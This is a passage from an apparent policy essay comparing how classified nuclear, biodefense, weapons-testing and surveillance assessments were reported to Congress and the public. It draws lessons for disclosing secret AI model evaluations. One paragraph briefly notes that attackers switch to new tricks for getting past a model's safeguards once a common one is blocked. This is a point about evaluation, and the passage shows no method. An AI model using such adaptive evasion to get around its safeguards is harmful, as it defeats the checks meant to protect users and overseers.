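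The AEC withheld the update from the public, but Wellock writes that "it was not secret". Nobody needed a clearance to read it, and the AEC could have published it at any time. In this respect it resembles the unclassified evaluations that CAISI finished but did not release.

The Joint Committee knew about the update because it had asked for it. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the committee in a short letter that the damage could be greater than the 1957 estimate, but he did not give the new figures. The committee could have demanded them. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) explains that the law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, and that the committee enforced this duty aggressively. But the committee had no rival in Congress on atomic energy, and when it agreed with the AEC it was a powerful ally. Congress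 renewed the liability law in 1965 without a public debate on the new numbers.

The AEC released the update only under outside pressure. It refused requests from antinuclear groups and then from Senator Mike Gravel. It promised Gravel a new study instead, but assigned the work to a few busy employees with a budget of about $200,000 and made no progress. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and AEC leaders decided they had to release the update. WISE International credits a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which may refer to the same dispute.

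The prospect of release helped the new study go ahead. Commissioner James Ramey had resisted any estimate of deaths, telling colleagues, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He gave way at the end of May 1973, when a much worse estimate was about to make headlines anyway. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars.

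AEC leaders expected the study to reassure people, and it did find that most accidents would do limited harm. But the 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the figure officials had been repeating. It also found that much of the risk came from small leaks and human error rather than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, partly rejected the study in 1979 because of flaws in its calculations. The accident at Three Mile Island that year involved weaknesses the study had identified.

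Secrecy was not the only cause of the delay. The methods Rasmussen used were new in 1965, and there was little data for them. But for eight years the AEC avoided public pressure to find out how likely an accident was.

### The Drell panel

Nuclear warheads were a harder problem, because much of the evidence about their safety was Restricted Data and really could help someone build a bomb. In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee dealt with this by having its own experts review the evidence.

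The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had raised safety concerns at a House hearing on February 27, according to *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a report to Congress by Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The committee recruited a panel of three senior physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford. The other two were Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. On May 3 the committee asked the energy secretary, James Watkins, to give the panel "full access" to his department, the laboratories and any studies in progress. Watkins promised that his department would cooperate.

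The most urgent concern was the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers that stood loaded on alert near runways. A fire or crash could set off the explosive in the warhead and scatter plutonium, or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. On May 23 the laboratory directors told senators that they all wanted the missile taken off the bombers. This appeared to surprise the Energy and Defense departments, and an Air Force spokesman called the SRAM-A "a safe weapon system", according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990). The same day, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney played down a separate problem with nuclear artillery shells, according to Stars and Stripes' *Bases weren't threatened by artillery shells, Cheney says* (1990).

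On June 8 Cheney announced that the SRAM-A missile would come off the alert bombers. The panel did not report until December, so it can't be credited with the decision. Its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), noted that people had raised concerns about the missile several times since 1974 and that the removal followed "public disclosure". Officials with every necessary clearance had been able to read the warnings for 16 years. A public hearing and a newspaper series then produced a decision in about two weeks, although an Air Force safety study was already under way and might have led to the same result.

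The panel divided its report by subject. It put its assessment of individual weapons in a secret section, along with an appendix of earlier warnings, and published the rest. The public part contains the actual safety standards. In an accident, for example, the chance that a warhead detonates prematurely must be below one in a million. The panel explained how a modern warhead meets this. Two separate switches, called strong links, must both close before the weapon can arm, and an accident has less than one chance in a thousand of getting past either one. If the switches fail independently, the chance of getting past both is:

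1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Readers could also learn that only 52% of the weapons had this system and only 25% had the type of explosive that is hard to set off by accident. The panel disclosed that new computer simulations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation for "some of the warheads" than experts had believed, but it did not name those warheads.

Outsiders worked out part of what was kept secret. A warhead should produce almost no nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the physicist Frank von Hippel noticed that the public text "hints" that some warheads failed this test, and that a separate public assessment by Kidder pointed to artillery shells. This helped public debate, but it also illustrates classification officials' worry that two documents, each safe to publish alone, can disclose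 more together.

In November 1990 Senator Edward Kennedy and four other members of Congress also asked for a longer report from Kidder, with access to the panel's briefing materials, to serve as an independent "peer review". They wanted it unclassified, with secret appendices where necessary. In the published version Kidder graded the safety of nearly every type of American warhead from A to D. Asterisks replace a few figures on the size of nuclear tests.

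Kidder shared the panel's concern about the W88 warhead on the new Trident II missile, where the explosive sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate. But he thought the panel had largely overlooked the older Trident I, which had the same problem and which the Navy had deployed in far larger numbers. The panel also wanted every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft to have a plutonium core that could survive a fuel fire. Kidder preferred to stop flying the weapons in peacetime and keep them away from active runways, which would cost less and need no nuclear tests.

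This second opinion was valuable because the laboratories had an interest in the answer. According to von Hippel, warhead safety became the laboratories' main argument against a ban on nuclear testing in 1990. Kidder estimated that 10 to 20 tests would be enough to bring the arsenal up to modern standards. Legislators who read only the laboratories' warnings would have known about the danger, but not that experts disagreed about how much testing it justified.

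On the panel's advice, the Navy began to load each Trident II missile into its submarine before attaching the warheads, so that an accident during loading could not set them off. The W88 survived, though its makers finished only about a third of the planned number. Scheber (2025) attributes this shortfall to the closure of the factory that made the warhead's plutonium cores and to President George H. W. Bush's arms reductions. The NNSA was still modernising the warhead in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA completes W88 Alt 370 warhead last production unit, pivots to SLCM-N* (2025). The Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the laboratories, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* in the mid-1990s that the panel's concerns had been "mostly resolved", in large part because the military had retired older weapons.

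### The spent fuel dispute

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress asked the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, whether terrorists could attack the pools and casks in which nuclear power plants store used fuel. It requested a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public. The Department of Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator whose rules the National Academies' committee was examining, jointly sponsored the study. *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, by the National Academies, acknowledges a grant from the NRC.

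The committee delivered its classified report to Congress and the two agencies in July 2004. The public version took nine more months. It had to leave out classified material and "safeguards information", which is unclassified detail about plant security that the law also protects. The NRC was the main authority on what counted as safeguards information. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NAS Document* (2004), the Academies asked the NRC on November 12 to review a proposed text. The NRC released its reply in December.

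In March 2005, the NRC published comments criticising the study about three weeks before the public could read it. The Academies' study director called the comments "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC was entitled to disagree, and its staff knew the plants well, but an agency that can delay the public version of a report should not be able to use the delay to publish its rebuttal first.

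The public version came out on April 6. Committee chair Louis Lanzerotti said it contained all the findings and recommendations of the classified report, without the protected details. The National Academies therefore published more than the "summary" Congress requested. ScienceBlog's *spent nuclear fuel storage poses terrorist threat* notes that the NRC cooperated in producing the public version, so the dispute did not end in a refusal.

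The committee found that an attack that drained a pool could, in some conditions, start a fire in the fuel and release a large amount of radioactive material. It suggested partial remedies, such as rearranging the fuel so that hot new assemblies sat among cooler old ones. It thought terrorists were unlikely to steal enough fuel for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Readers could not repeat the calculations behind these conclusions, but they could ask the owner of a local plant whether it had rearranged the fuel.

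The study's effect is harder to judge. In 2009 the NRC wrote into its regulations that plants must be able to keep fuel pools cool after explosions or fires destroy large areas of the site. That requirement originated in a 2002 NRC order, issued before the study began, so the study probably reinforced work already in progress.

### Letters that officials may not edit

The Drell panel was troubled by how slowly warnings reached senior officials. An earlier review had found that engineers knew in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The panel recommended "red teams" to challenge each design. It also wanted the directors of the weapons laboratories to have direct access to the secretaries of energy and defense in exceptional cases.

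In December 2002 Congress passed a law with some of the same features, which was codified for many years at 50 U.S.C. 2525 and is now at 10 U.S.C. 6117. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress Regarding the Condition*, the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who would direct the use of the weapons, must each year assess every weapon type they are responsible for. Red teams help the laboratories by challenging their conclusions.

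The assessments then go to Congress in three steps:

1. Each laboratory head and the commander report to their own cabinet secretary, for energy or defense.
2. The two secretaries send every report to the president without changing it. They may add comments.
3. The president forwards the reports and the secretaries' comments to Congress in March, and may add more comments.

Suppose a laboratory director thinks an ageing part has made a warhead less safe, and the energy secretary disagrees. The secretary can write a rebuttal, but Congress receives it along with the director's original wording. Passing on the original wording would also have helped in the hypothetical case of the AI company whose executives shorten a safety team's warning before it reaches the board.

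However, the rule can't stop a director from softening the letter before sending it. The laboratory directors work for NNSA contractors, depend on the NNSA for their budgets, and judge weapons that their own laboratories designed. The red teams reduce this problem but do not remove it.

The procedure is a good way to inform Congress, but the letters are classified and there is no unclassified account, so the public mostly gets reassurance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, for instance, quotes an employee on how the laboratory gives national leaders confidence in the stockpile every year. Officials have also regularly announced the conclusion that the weapons did not need underground explosive tests. An outsider can't tell from these statements whether a director attached serious reservations, or whether a letter has ever changed a decision.

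### Why some cases worked better

| Assessment | Who wrote it | Who controlled publication | Delay before a public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 update | The AEC's own laboratory | The AEC | About eight years |
| Drell panel | Three outside physicists | The House committee, apart from classified sections | None |
| Spent fuel study | An independent committee | The National Academies, after the NRC's review | About nine months |
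| Stockpile letters | Laboratory heads and a military commander | The executive branch | No regular public version |

Congress's interest was not enough by itself. The Joint Committee asked for the WASH-740 update and had a strong legal right to it, but the AEC wrote the update, held it and decided whether to release it. The Drell panel and the spent fuel committee could see secret evidence but did not work for the officials whose decisions they were judging. They were not fully independent, since Foster had run a weapons laboratory and the NRC helped pay for the fuel study. Still, each group reported to Congress as well as to the executive branch, so no single agency could quietly withhold the findings.

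Separating conclusions from sensitive details also helped. The Drell panel published the safety standards and removed the sections on particular weapons. The spent fuel committee published every recommendation and removed details of how an attack might work. The AEC had much less to protect in 1965 but published nothing.

Four cases are a small sample, biased towards secrets that eventually came out. The sample would not include a classified assessment that officials successfully suppressed, or one they handled so well in private that nobody had a reason to complain.

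### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear weapons change slowly. The Department of Defense listed seven families of weapons in the American arsenal in 2020, and all seven were already in Kidder's report of 1991. A finding about one of them could take years to reach Congress and still be useful. AI developers, however, may replace a model within months. Nine months passed between the classified and public reports on spent fuel, the same time as between the system cards for Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If officials wrote letters about AI models once a year, as they do for warheads, a company could release and withdraw a model before Congress read anything about it.

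A deadline tied to the release of each model would work better than an annual one. The heads of the testing teams at the Commerce Department's centre, the NSA and the NNSA could each send Congress an unedited assessment before a model went on sale, or within days afterwards. A longer review like the Drell panel's would then be most useful if it focused on how the agencies test models, because the same methods may be used for several generations of models. Much of the panel's most durable advice was about methods, such as its advice that officials should prove a weapon was safe instead of accepting a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

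The government also owned the missiles it was worried about, so Cheney could order them removed from bombers. The government has less control over a company's AI model. Even export controls like those it used against Anthropic in June 2026 could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. A warning issued after that point can still help people defend themselves.

In another respect, outsiders are better placed to check official claims about AI. Private citizens could not test a SRAM-A missile in a fire to check the Air Force's assurances, but anyone with access to a released model can test how well it writes code or finds software flaws. Independent researchers can therefore check some official findings about hacking without reading them, though they cannot check findings about nuclear weapons this way.

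Nuclear engineers also had numerical safety standards. The Drell panel conceded that experiments could not confirm that every risk was below one in a million, but the number still gave reviewers a specific standard to debate. The threshold for a covered frontier model under EO 14409 is classified, so an outside panel on AI would need permission to see the standard before it could apply it.

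## What happened when biodefense risk assessments were kept secret?

In January 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent the White House a secret report ranking 28 biological agents by the danger they would pose in terrorists' hands. Outside experts who read it advised the government not to base decisions on it. Earlier, in 2001, the press had revealed three secret biodefense projects. Government lawyers had approved them, although some officials thought they came close to breaking a treaty.

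### A chain of probabilities

President George W. Bush ordered DHS in 2004 to assess the biological threat every two years, so the government could decide where to spend its biodefense money. A DHS centre in Maryland produced the first assessment. Officials had originally intended to classify all the DHS centre's work, according to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

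DHS borrowed its method from nuclear safety. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* traces it to the Rasmussen study of reactor accidents in the 1970s. The method uses an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack. DHS's tree had 17 steps. At some of them the attacker makes a choice, such as a target. At others the authorities may intercept the attack or detect it. Every branch has a probability, and each complete path through the tree is a scenario. To get the risk from one agent, DHS multiplied the probabilities along each path by the expected number of deaths, then added up the results:

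risk = sum over all scenarios of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₇ × expected deaths)

A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and could kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 30,000, it would add 0.000003 expected deaths to the total. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

Bioterrorist attacks have been too rare for anyone to calculate these probabilities from past cases, so experts estimated them. Most of the experts worked for the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, the contractor that built the model. Separate computer models estimated the deaths.

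### The reviewers and what they read

DHS paid for an outside review by the National Research Council, which then ran the National Academies' studies. The review committee had 13 members and was led by Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy (National Research Council, 2008). Most were specialists in statistics, risk or decision-making, and a few came from medicine and public health. The committee questioned the model's builders and eventually received the full secret report.

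The committee at first had only briefings, and its interim report of November 2006 judged the method incomplete but mostly in line with accepted practice. The final report, *A Call for Change* (2008), was far harsher, and the committee said it had since read the whole assessment. DHS (2008) disputed that account in a long technical reply. Its security records showed that copies had gone to Parnell, to another member and to the Academies' headquarters on October 16, 2006, before the interim report came out.

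### Missing totals and a wrong formula

One fault was that DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total for all 28, and left out the total. Suppose there were only two agents, with expected losses of 600 and 400 lives. The report would show them as 0.6 and 0.4, and it would show the same figures if better defences cut both losses by two-thirds. A president who read it every two years could not tell whether the country was getting safer, and other experts could not check the figures against their own calculations.

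Secrecy doesn't explain the omission, because the full figures would also have been classified. The committee guessed that somebody had wanted to soften alarming numbers. DHS replied that White House and department officials had asked for relative risks, and that a White House official had told the committee he was satisfied with them. A ranking is enough to decide which agent to study first, but not how much to spend on biodefense overall.

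The committee also found a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a first attack succeeds and the attackers continue until an attempt fails, with each further attempt succeeding with probability λ. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula in DHS's report gave 1.25, and the correction Battelle offered gave 91.

DHS called the first formula a typographical error and said it had no effect on the results. The number of repeated attacks changed only the overall frequency of attacks, which cancelled out when DHS divided by the total. If so, the mistake left the ranking unchanged only because of this division, a practice the committee had criticised. The division would also have prevented anyone from noticing the mistake by reading the results.

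DHS also seems to have been right about the model of how diseases spread. The committee thought the model needed data that did not exist. DHS said the committee had looked at slides about a model planned for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

### Treating an attacker like an earthquake

The committee's most important objection was that DHS treated a terrorist's decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. That makes sense for the failure of a reactor valve, but a terrorist may look for the weakest target. In DHS's model, the probability that terrorists would choose an agent stayed the same even if scientists discovered that it was much deadlier than they had thought.

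In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) applied the event-tree method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is less convincing than the general objection, because an event tree adds up many unlikely scenarios and the total can still be large. A more serious problem is that the method keeps the same probabilities even after defences change.

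Suppose an attacker will strike one of two sites. An attack would cause 1,000 units of damage at site A and 800 at site B. Experts put the chance of an attack on A at 70% and on B at 30%. The government can afford either to protect A heavily, which would cut the damage there to 200, or to protect both sites moderately, which would cut the damage at each to 500.

With fixed probabilities, the expected damage after protecting only A is:

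0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 800 = 380

But an attacker who sees the new defences and wants to do as much damage as possible will go to B and cause 800.

| Defence | Expected damage with fixed probabilities | Damage if the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 1,000 |
| Protect A only | 380 | 800 |
| Protect both | 500 | 500 |

If the probabilities are treated as fixed, protecting only A looks best and appears to cut the damage by 60%. If the attacker responds to the protection, however, this cuts the damage by only 20%, and protecting both sites is much better. The advice to protect only A would therefore be wrong even if the experts' original estimate of 70% was accurate.

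The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three other types of model. In all three, analysts work out the attacker's choice from the attacker's aims and the defences, instead of asking experts how likely each choice is.

DHS answered that the experts had already considered terrorists' aims when they made their estimates. It also thought the committee's approach assumed an unrealistically clever attacker, because terrorists do not have the government's computer models and so may not know which attack would do the most damage.

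This objection is reasonable, and the example can account for it. Suppose there is a probability q that the attacker notices the defences at A and switches to B, and otherwise chooses as the experts predicted. Protecting only A then gives expected damage of 380 + 420q. This is less than 500 only if q is below about 29%, so the government can prefer protecting both sites without assuming a brilliant attacker. It does have to estimate how likely the attacker is to respond to the defences, which the 2006 method did not require.

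AI testers could make a similar mistake. Suppose they find that one trick accounts for most successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and the developer blocks it. If the testers then assume that attackers will keep using each trick as often as before, they will overestimate the improvement, because some attackers will switch to a trick that still works.

### "Should not be used"

A National Research Council committee unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults, and that an independent panel of senior experts oversee the work. Alan Washburn, a retired professor of operations research whom the committee had consulted, agreed that the method was not yet rigorous, but called the report "a remarkable accomplishment" given the size of the task and the time available. Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, also complained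 that he had struggled to work out what DHS had done because it had described its calculations in English instead of mathematics, a problem that better writing would have solved without declassifying anything.

DHS thought the recommendation went much too far. It pointed out that a second, simpler analysis in the same report had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. It also noted that the outside experts who reviewed the committee's draft for the National Academies could not read the secret assessment, so they had to rely on the committee's description of it. Any public review of a secret document has this weakness, unless some of the people who check the review have clearances too.

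DHS received the draft review in January 2008 to check it for secrets, and also used the time to write its rebuttal. The review came out in September. The committee says it revised a few statements after the security check because readers might have misinterpreted them, but it kept its main conclusion. As in the spent fuel dispute, the agency had months to prepare its reply before the public saw the criticism.

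The public version still explained the 17 steps, printed the faulty formula and illustrated the main chart with invented data. Readers could follow the argument about the method without learning how DHS had ranked any agent.

### What DHS changed

DHS promised in October 2008 to adopt every "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendation, according to its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008). That left DHS to decide which ones qualified. In the 2008 assessment, it corrected the formula and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It also planned research on models in which terrorists make decisions. But it continued to report relative risks, using a slightly different calculation that a committee member had helped to develop. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in the 2008 assessment would have altered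 the committee's findings.

The National Research Council's later, broader *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found many of the department's models weak and "not on a trajectory to improve". It rejected calculating terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences as if they were independent, because a choice that affects one of them can change the others. It rated DHS's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art. Those models draw on more data, and analysts can compare their predictions with real disasters. The review's chapter *The Path Forward* recommended careful documentation, transparency and outside peer review.

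The GAO reported in 2012 that some of DHS's emergency plans drew directly on the department's assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while others did not use them at all. The department had no specific guidance on when officials should consult them. Even an accurate secret assessment can therefore fail, because the people who need it may not know they should use it.

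Congress was poorly placed to notice any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Efforts to Address the Threat of Bioterrorism* points out that responsibility for bioterrorism was spread across many committees. Few of their members could have checked the formula for repeated attacks.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows research on defenses against them. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in The New York Times on September 4, reported that the United States had been secretly copying the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said the aim was to understand the threat.

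There were three projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. In Bacchus, the Defense Department set up a small production plant in Nevada to see whether terrorists could build one without attracting attention. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a modified strain of anthrax and find out whether it threatened American troops.

The White House replied that the National Security Council and the appropriate congressional committees had known about the research, according to Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research* (2001). This reply does not establish how much officials told them about each project, or whether any member of Congress saw the legal reasoning. Some former Clinton administration officials reportedly said the White House had not known the full extent of the work.

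### A treaty question settled in private

Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the bomb tests were defensive and therefore legal. Some officials, including arms control specialists at the State Department, disagreed. The treaty's first article contains support for both positions. One clause prohibits biological agents unless their type and quantity are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. Another prohibits weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", but does not repeat the exception for protection.

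The CIA's defenders could reply that a model bomb built for a laboratory test is not designed for hostile purposes. Critics could answer that the Soviet Union designed the original for hostile purposes, and that the reason for copying it makes no difference. Neither interpretation is absurd, but a government that judges itself can easily meet a standard based on purpose, because outsiders must rely on its own account of what it intended.

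Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the United States had complied with the treaty "in all instances", according to the transcript in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). She explained that the treaty permits work with small quantities of an agent for protection. That answer fits Jefferson better than Clear Vision, because it concerns the treaty's clause on agents, not the one on weapons. A reporter then asked whether Russia's work had complied with the treaty. In her reply, recorded in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001), Clarke spoke of American concern about the spread of such technology, whatever its source, but did not answer yes or no.

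Foreign governments had little chance to challenge the American interpretation. The treaty has no inspectors, and although a member can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, the United States has a veto there. Members also exchange annual declarations about their biodefense programmes, but the United States had left these projects out of its own.

### The effect on other countries' trust

A few weeks before the disclosure, the United States had rejected a draft agreement to enforce the treaty, and officials reportedly said this was partly to protect such projects. The Times of London expected the disclosure to deepen the rift between President Bush and other Western governments. The Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament group, listed an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried Russians.

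*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) found that most governments nevertheless said little. This is weak evidence that the secrecy did no harm. The September 11 attacks came a week after the newspaper article, and few allies would have wanted a dispute with Washington over biodefense while anthrax letters were killing Americans that autumn. The lasting harm is also hard to measure. The next time the United States accused another country of hiding a weapons programme behind defensive research, that country could cite the secret American research in Nevada.

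### An error and an uncontested judgment

The government had good reasons for some of the secrecy in both cases. Terrorists could have learned from DHS's ranking which agents the government thought most dangerous, and from the details behind it where the defences were weakest. A full account of Bacchus might have helped somebody build a plant without being noticed, and the results of Jefferson could have exposed a weakness in the protection of American troops. But avoiding these risks did not require DHS to leave a total out of a secret report, or the government to keep its interpretation of a public treaty secret.

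The two failures need different remedies. DHS and its contractor made technical mistakes that the officials using the assessment did not catch. Thirteen well-chosen outsiders with access to the full report found them without making the ranking public. A classified AI benchmark with a badly designed scoring method would need the same kind of outside review.

Clearing more experts would not have been enough to settle whether Clear Vision was legal. Officials inside the government had already raised the main objection and lost the argument. Other governments, legal scholars and most of Congress could not take part because they did not know about the project. To settle that kind of question, the government would have to publish its legal reasoning and enough of the facts for outsiders to contest it, even if it kept the test results secret.

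## What would make an unclassified summary informative?

An unclassified summary is informative only if a different finding would have changed its text. The paragraph on nuclear risk in Anthropic's system cards fails this test because it could fit almost any result.

A little arithmetic makes the test more precise. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above some danger threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4. After reading the summary, the reader should multiply those odds by this ratio:

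P(this text, if the model is above) / P(this text, if the model is below)

If officials would publish the same text either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should still see a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold. If they would write "below the threshold" for 90% of models that are below it and 10% of those above it, the ratio is 1/9. The odds then fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 36, a chance of under 3%. So a summary can be useful even if it gives no technical detail and officials are sometimes wrong.

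American agencies already publish short accounts of several kinds of secret finding, and some of these accounts pass the test much better than others.

### Mock attacks on power plants

The law requires the NRC to report to two committees of Congress every year, in classified and unclassified form, on its mock attacks on nuclear plants. A team of pretend attackers tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop them. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 covers 33 exercises. The guards' defence was effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one, where the attackers reached some but not all of the equipment they needed.

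Readers can account for every exercise. The NRC held 18 inspections with two exercises each, or 36 in all, and it explains that it cancelled three, two because of bad weather and one because of a government shutdown. It also gives the number of ineffective exercises for each year since 2018, so the public would know if guards had failed in ten exercises in 2025. The number has never been above two.

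The public does not learn which plants failed or how the attackers got in, because those details are in a nonpublic enclosure. People who live near a plant can look up whether it has a security finding above "Green", the lowest level of significance. But every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a Green finding, so they could not learn this way that their plant's guards had failed.

The figures may also become less informative while looking the same. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe one exercise that the plant runs, instead of running two of its own. An "effective" result will then be weaker evidence, because the plant will have helped design the attack.

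### The Pentagon's test report

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Most usefully, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) separates the quality of a test from the performance of the weapon. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. In 10 of its 28 reports on particular systems, it had too little data for a full assessment.

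If an AI tester reports only that a model showed no dangerous ability, readers can't tell whether the model is harmless or the test was too weak to find the danger.

According to the text on GovInfo, federal law also requires the director to ask the heads of the military departments for comments and attach them as an appendix, so the report includes any criticism they make. If a department misses the deadline, the director can publish without its comments but must point out that they are missing.

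In January 2022, however, the office issued a public edition and a second edition that only Congress and the Defense Department could read. The second contained "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified material that officials may not release freely. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) reports that the military services decided what to restrict. The public entry on the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter with a history of more than 100 technical flaws, kept a description of the aircraft and a list of test events but left out the assessment of its performance, so readers could not tell from the entry how well the helicopter had performed.

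Readers also could not tell how much was missing. The public edition marked omissions for 22 programmes. After a journalist obtained the restricted edition, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial ‘controlled’ tester report* (2022) counted 58 programmes with restricted material, so at least 36 entries had unmarked omissions. The restricted material on the F-35 fighter was mostly public already, including the weapons it carries. Dan Grazier of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, agreed that details of the aircraft's radar signature and cyber weaknesses should stay secret, but found none in the restricted passages.

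The office's director, Nickolas Guertin, argued that a restricted edition let it be more open with Congress. This is a fair point, because authors may write less if they know foreign governments will read their work. It justifies giving Congress a fuller edition, but not leaving results out of the public one. In December 2022 Congress required a version without those restrictions, and the next month the office returned to a single public report, as described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023).

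The dispute returned on July 30, 2026, when the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, although anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files in mid-August. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees asked for the reports to be restored and cited GAO's finding that a 2025 reorganisation had cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. A law requiring a good public report is therefore not enough, because officials can still make the report hard to find or leave too few people to do the work behind it.

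### Counting software flaws

When a US agency discovers a software flaw that the maker does not know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials from several agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Federal law requires an annual classified report on the process, with a public appendix containing two numbers: how many flaws the government disclosed, and how many of those the makers are known to have fixed.

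The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is one page long. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of them from reconsidered cases begun in earlier years. The appendix lists the number fixed as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

The most important missing number is how many flaws the government reviewed. Officials have claimed in the past that they disclose more than 90% of them, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. If that was true in 2023, the 39 disclosures mean the government reviewed at most 43 flaws and kept no more than four secret. The appendix would be identical if the government had reviewed 400 and kept 361 secret, so readers cannot use it to check the claim.

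The law itself causes this problem by assigning the number of flaws reviewed to the classified part. An AI agency could fully comply with a similar law by publishing how many dangerous findings it had passed on to developers, without revealing how many it had kept to itself.

### Rulings of a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Since 2015, the Director of National Intelligence has had to review every ruling with a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. If even a redacted version would endanger national security, the director can withhold the whole ruling, but the attorney general must then write a public summary of the legal interpretation. The law, available on GovInfo, requires the summary to state that it is not part of the court's opinion.

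These summaries need not contain any numbers. Readers lose facts, such as who the target was or what technology the government used, but they can still learn the reasoning. ODNI's *Release of Three Opinions Issued by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* describes a published opinion in which the court explained why it had not appointed an outside adviser on a new legal question. It had no panel of advisers yet, the request was an emergency, and the government had already stopped the surveillance. A lawyer can disagree with any of these reasons without knowing whose communications the government was monitoring.

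The arrangement has two weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. The attorney general runs the department that argues the government's cases before the court, so the summary of a ruling comes from one of the parties. Congress added a 180-day limit in 2024, but the period begins only when the review starts, and the law sets no deadline for starting it.

### A model summary for AI

An unclassified summary of a classified AI evaluation could include a complete count, as the NRC's does, and judge the test itself separately, as DOT&E does. It could also be required even when the original stays secret, as under the surveillance law. The summary would need about ten fields.

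| Field | What to publish | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether the public got the same one | No, once the model is on sale |
| Dates | Start and end of the test, and date of release | No |
| Tester | Every agency and contractor involved | Little, without the names of staff |
| Hours and staff | Total working hours and number of testers | Little |
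| Risk areas | Those covered and those omitted | Somewhat: an omitted area may have weak defences |
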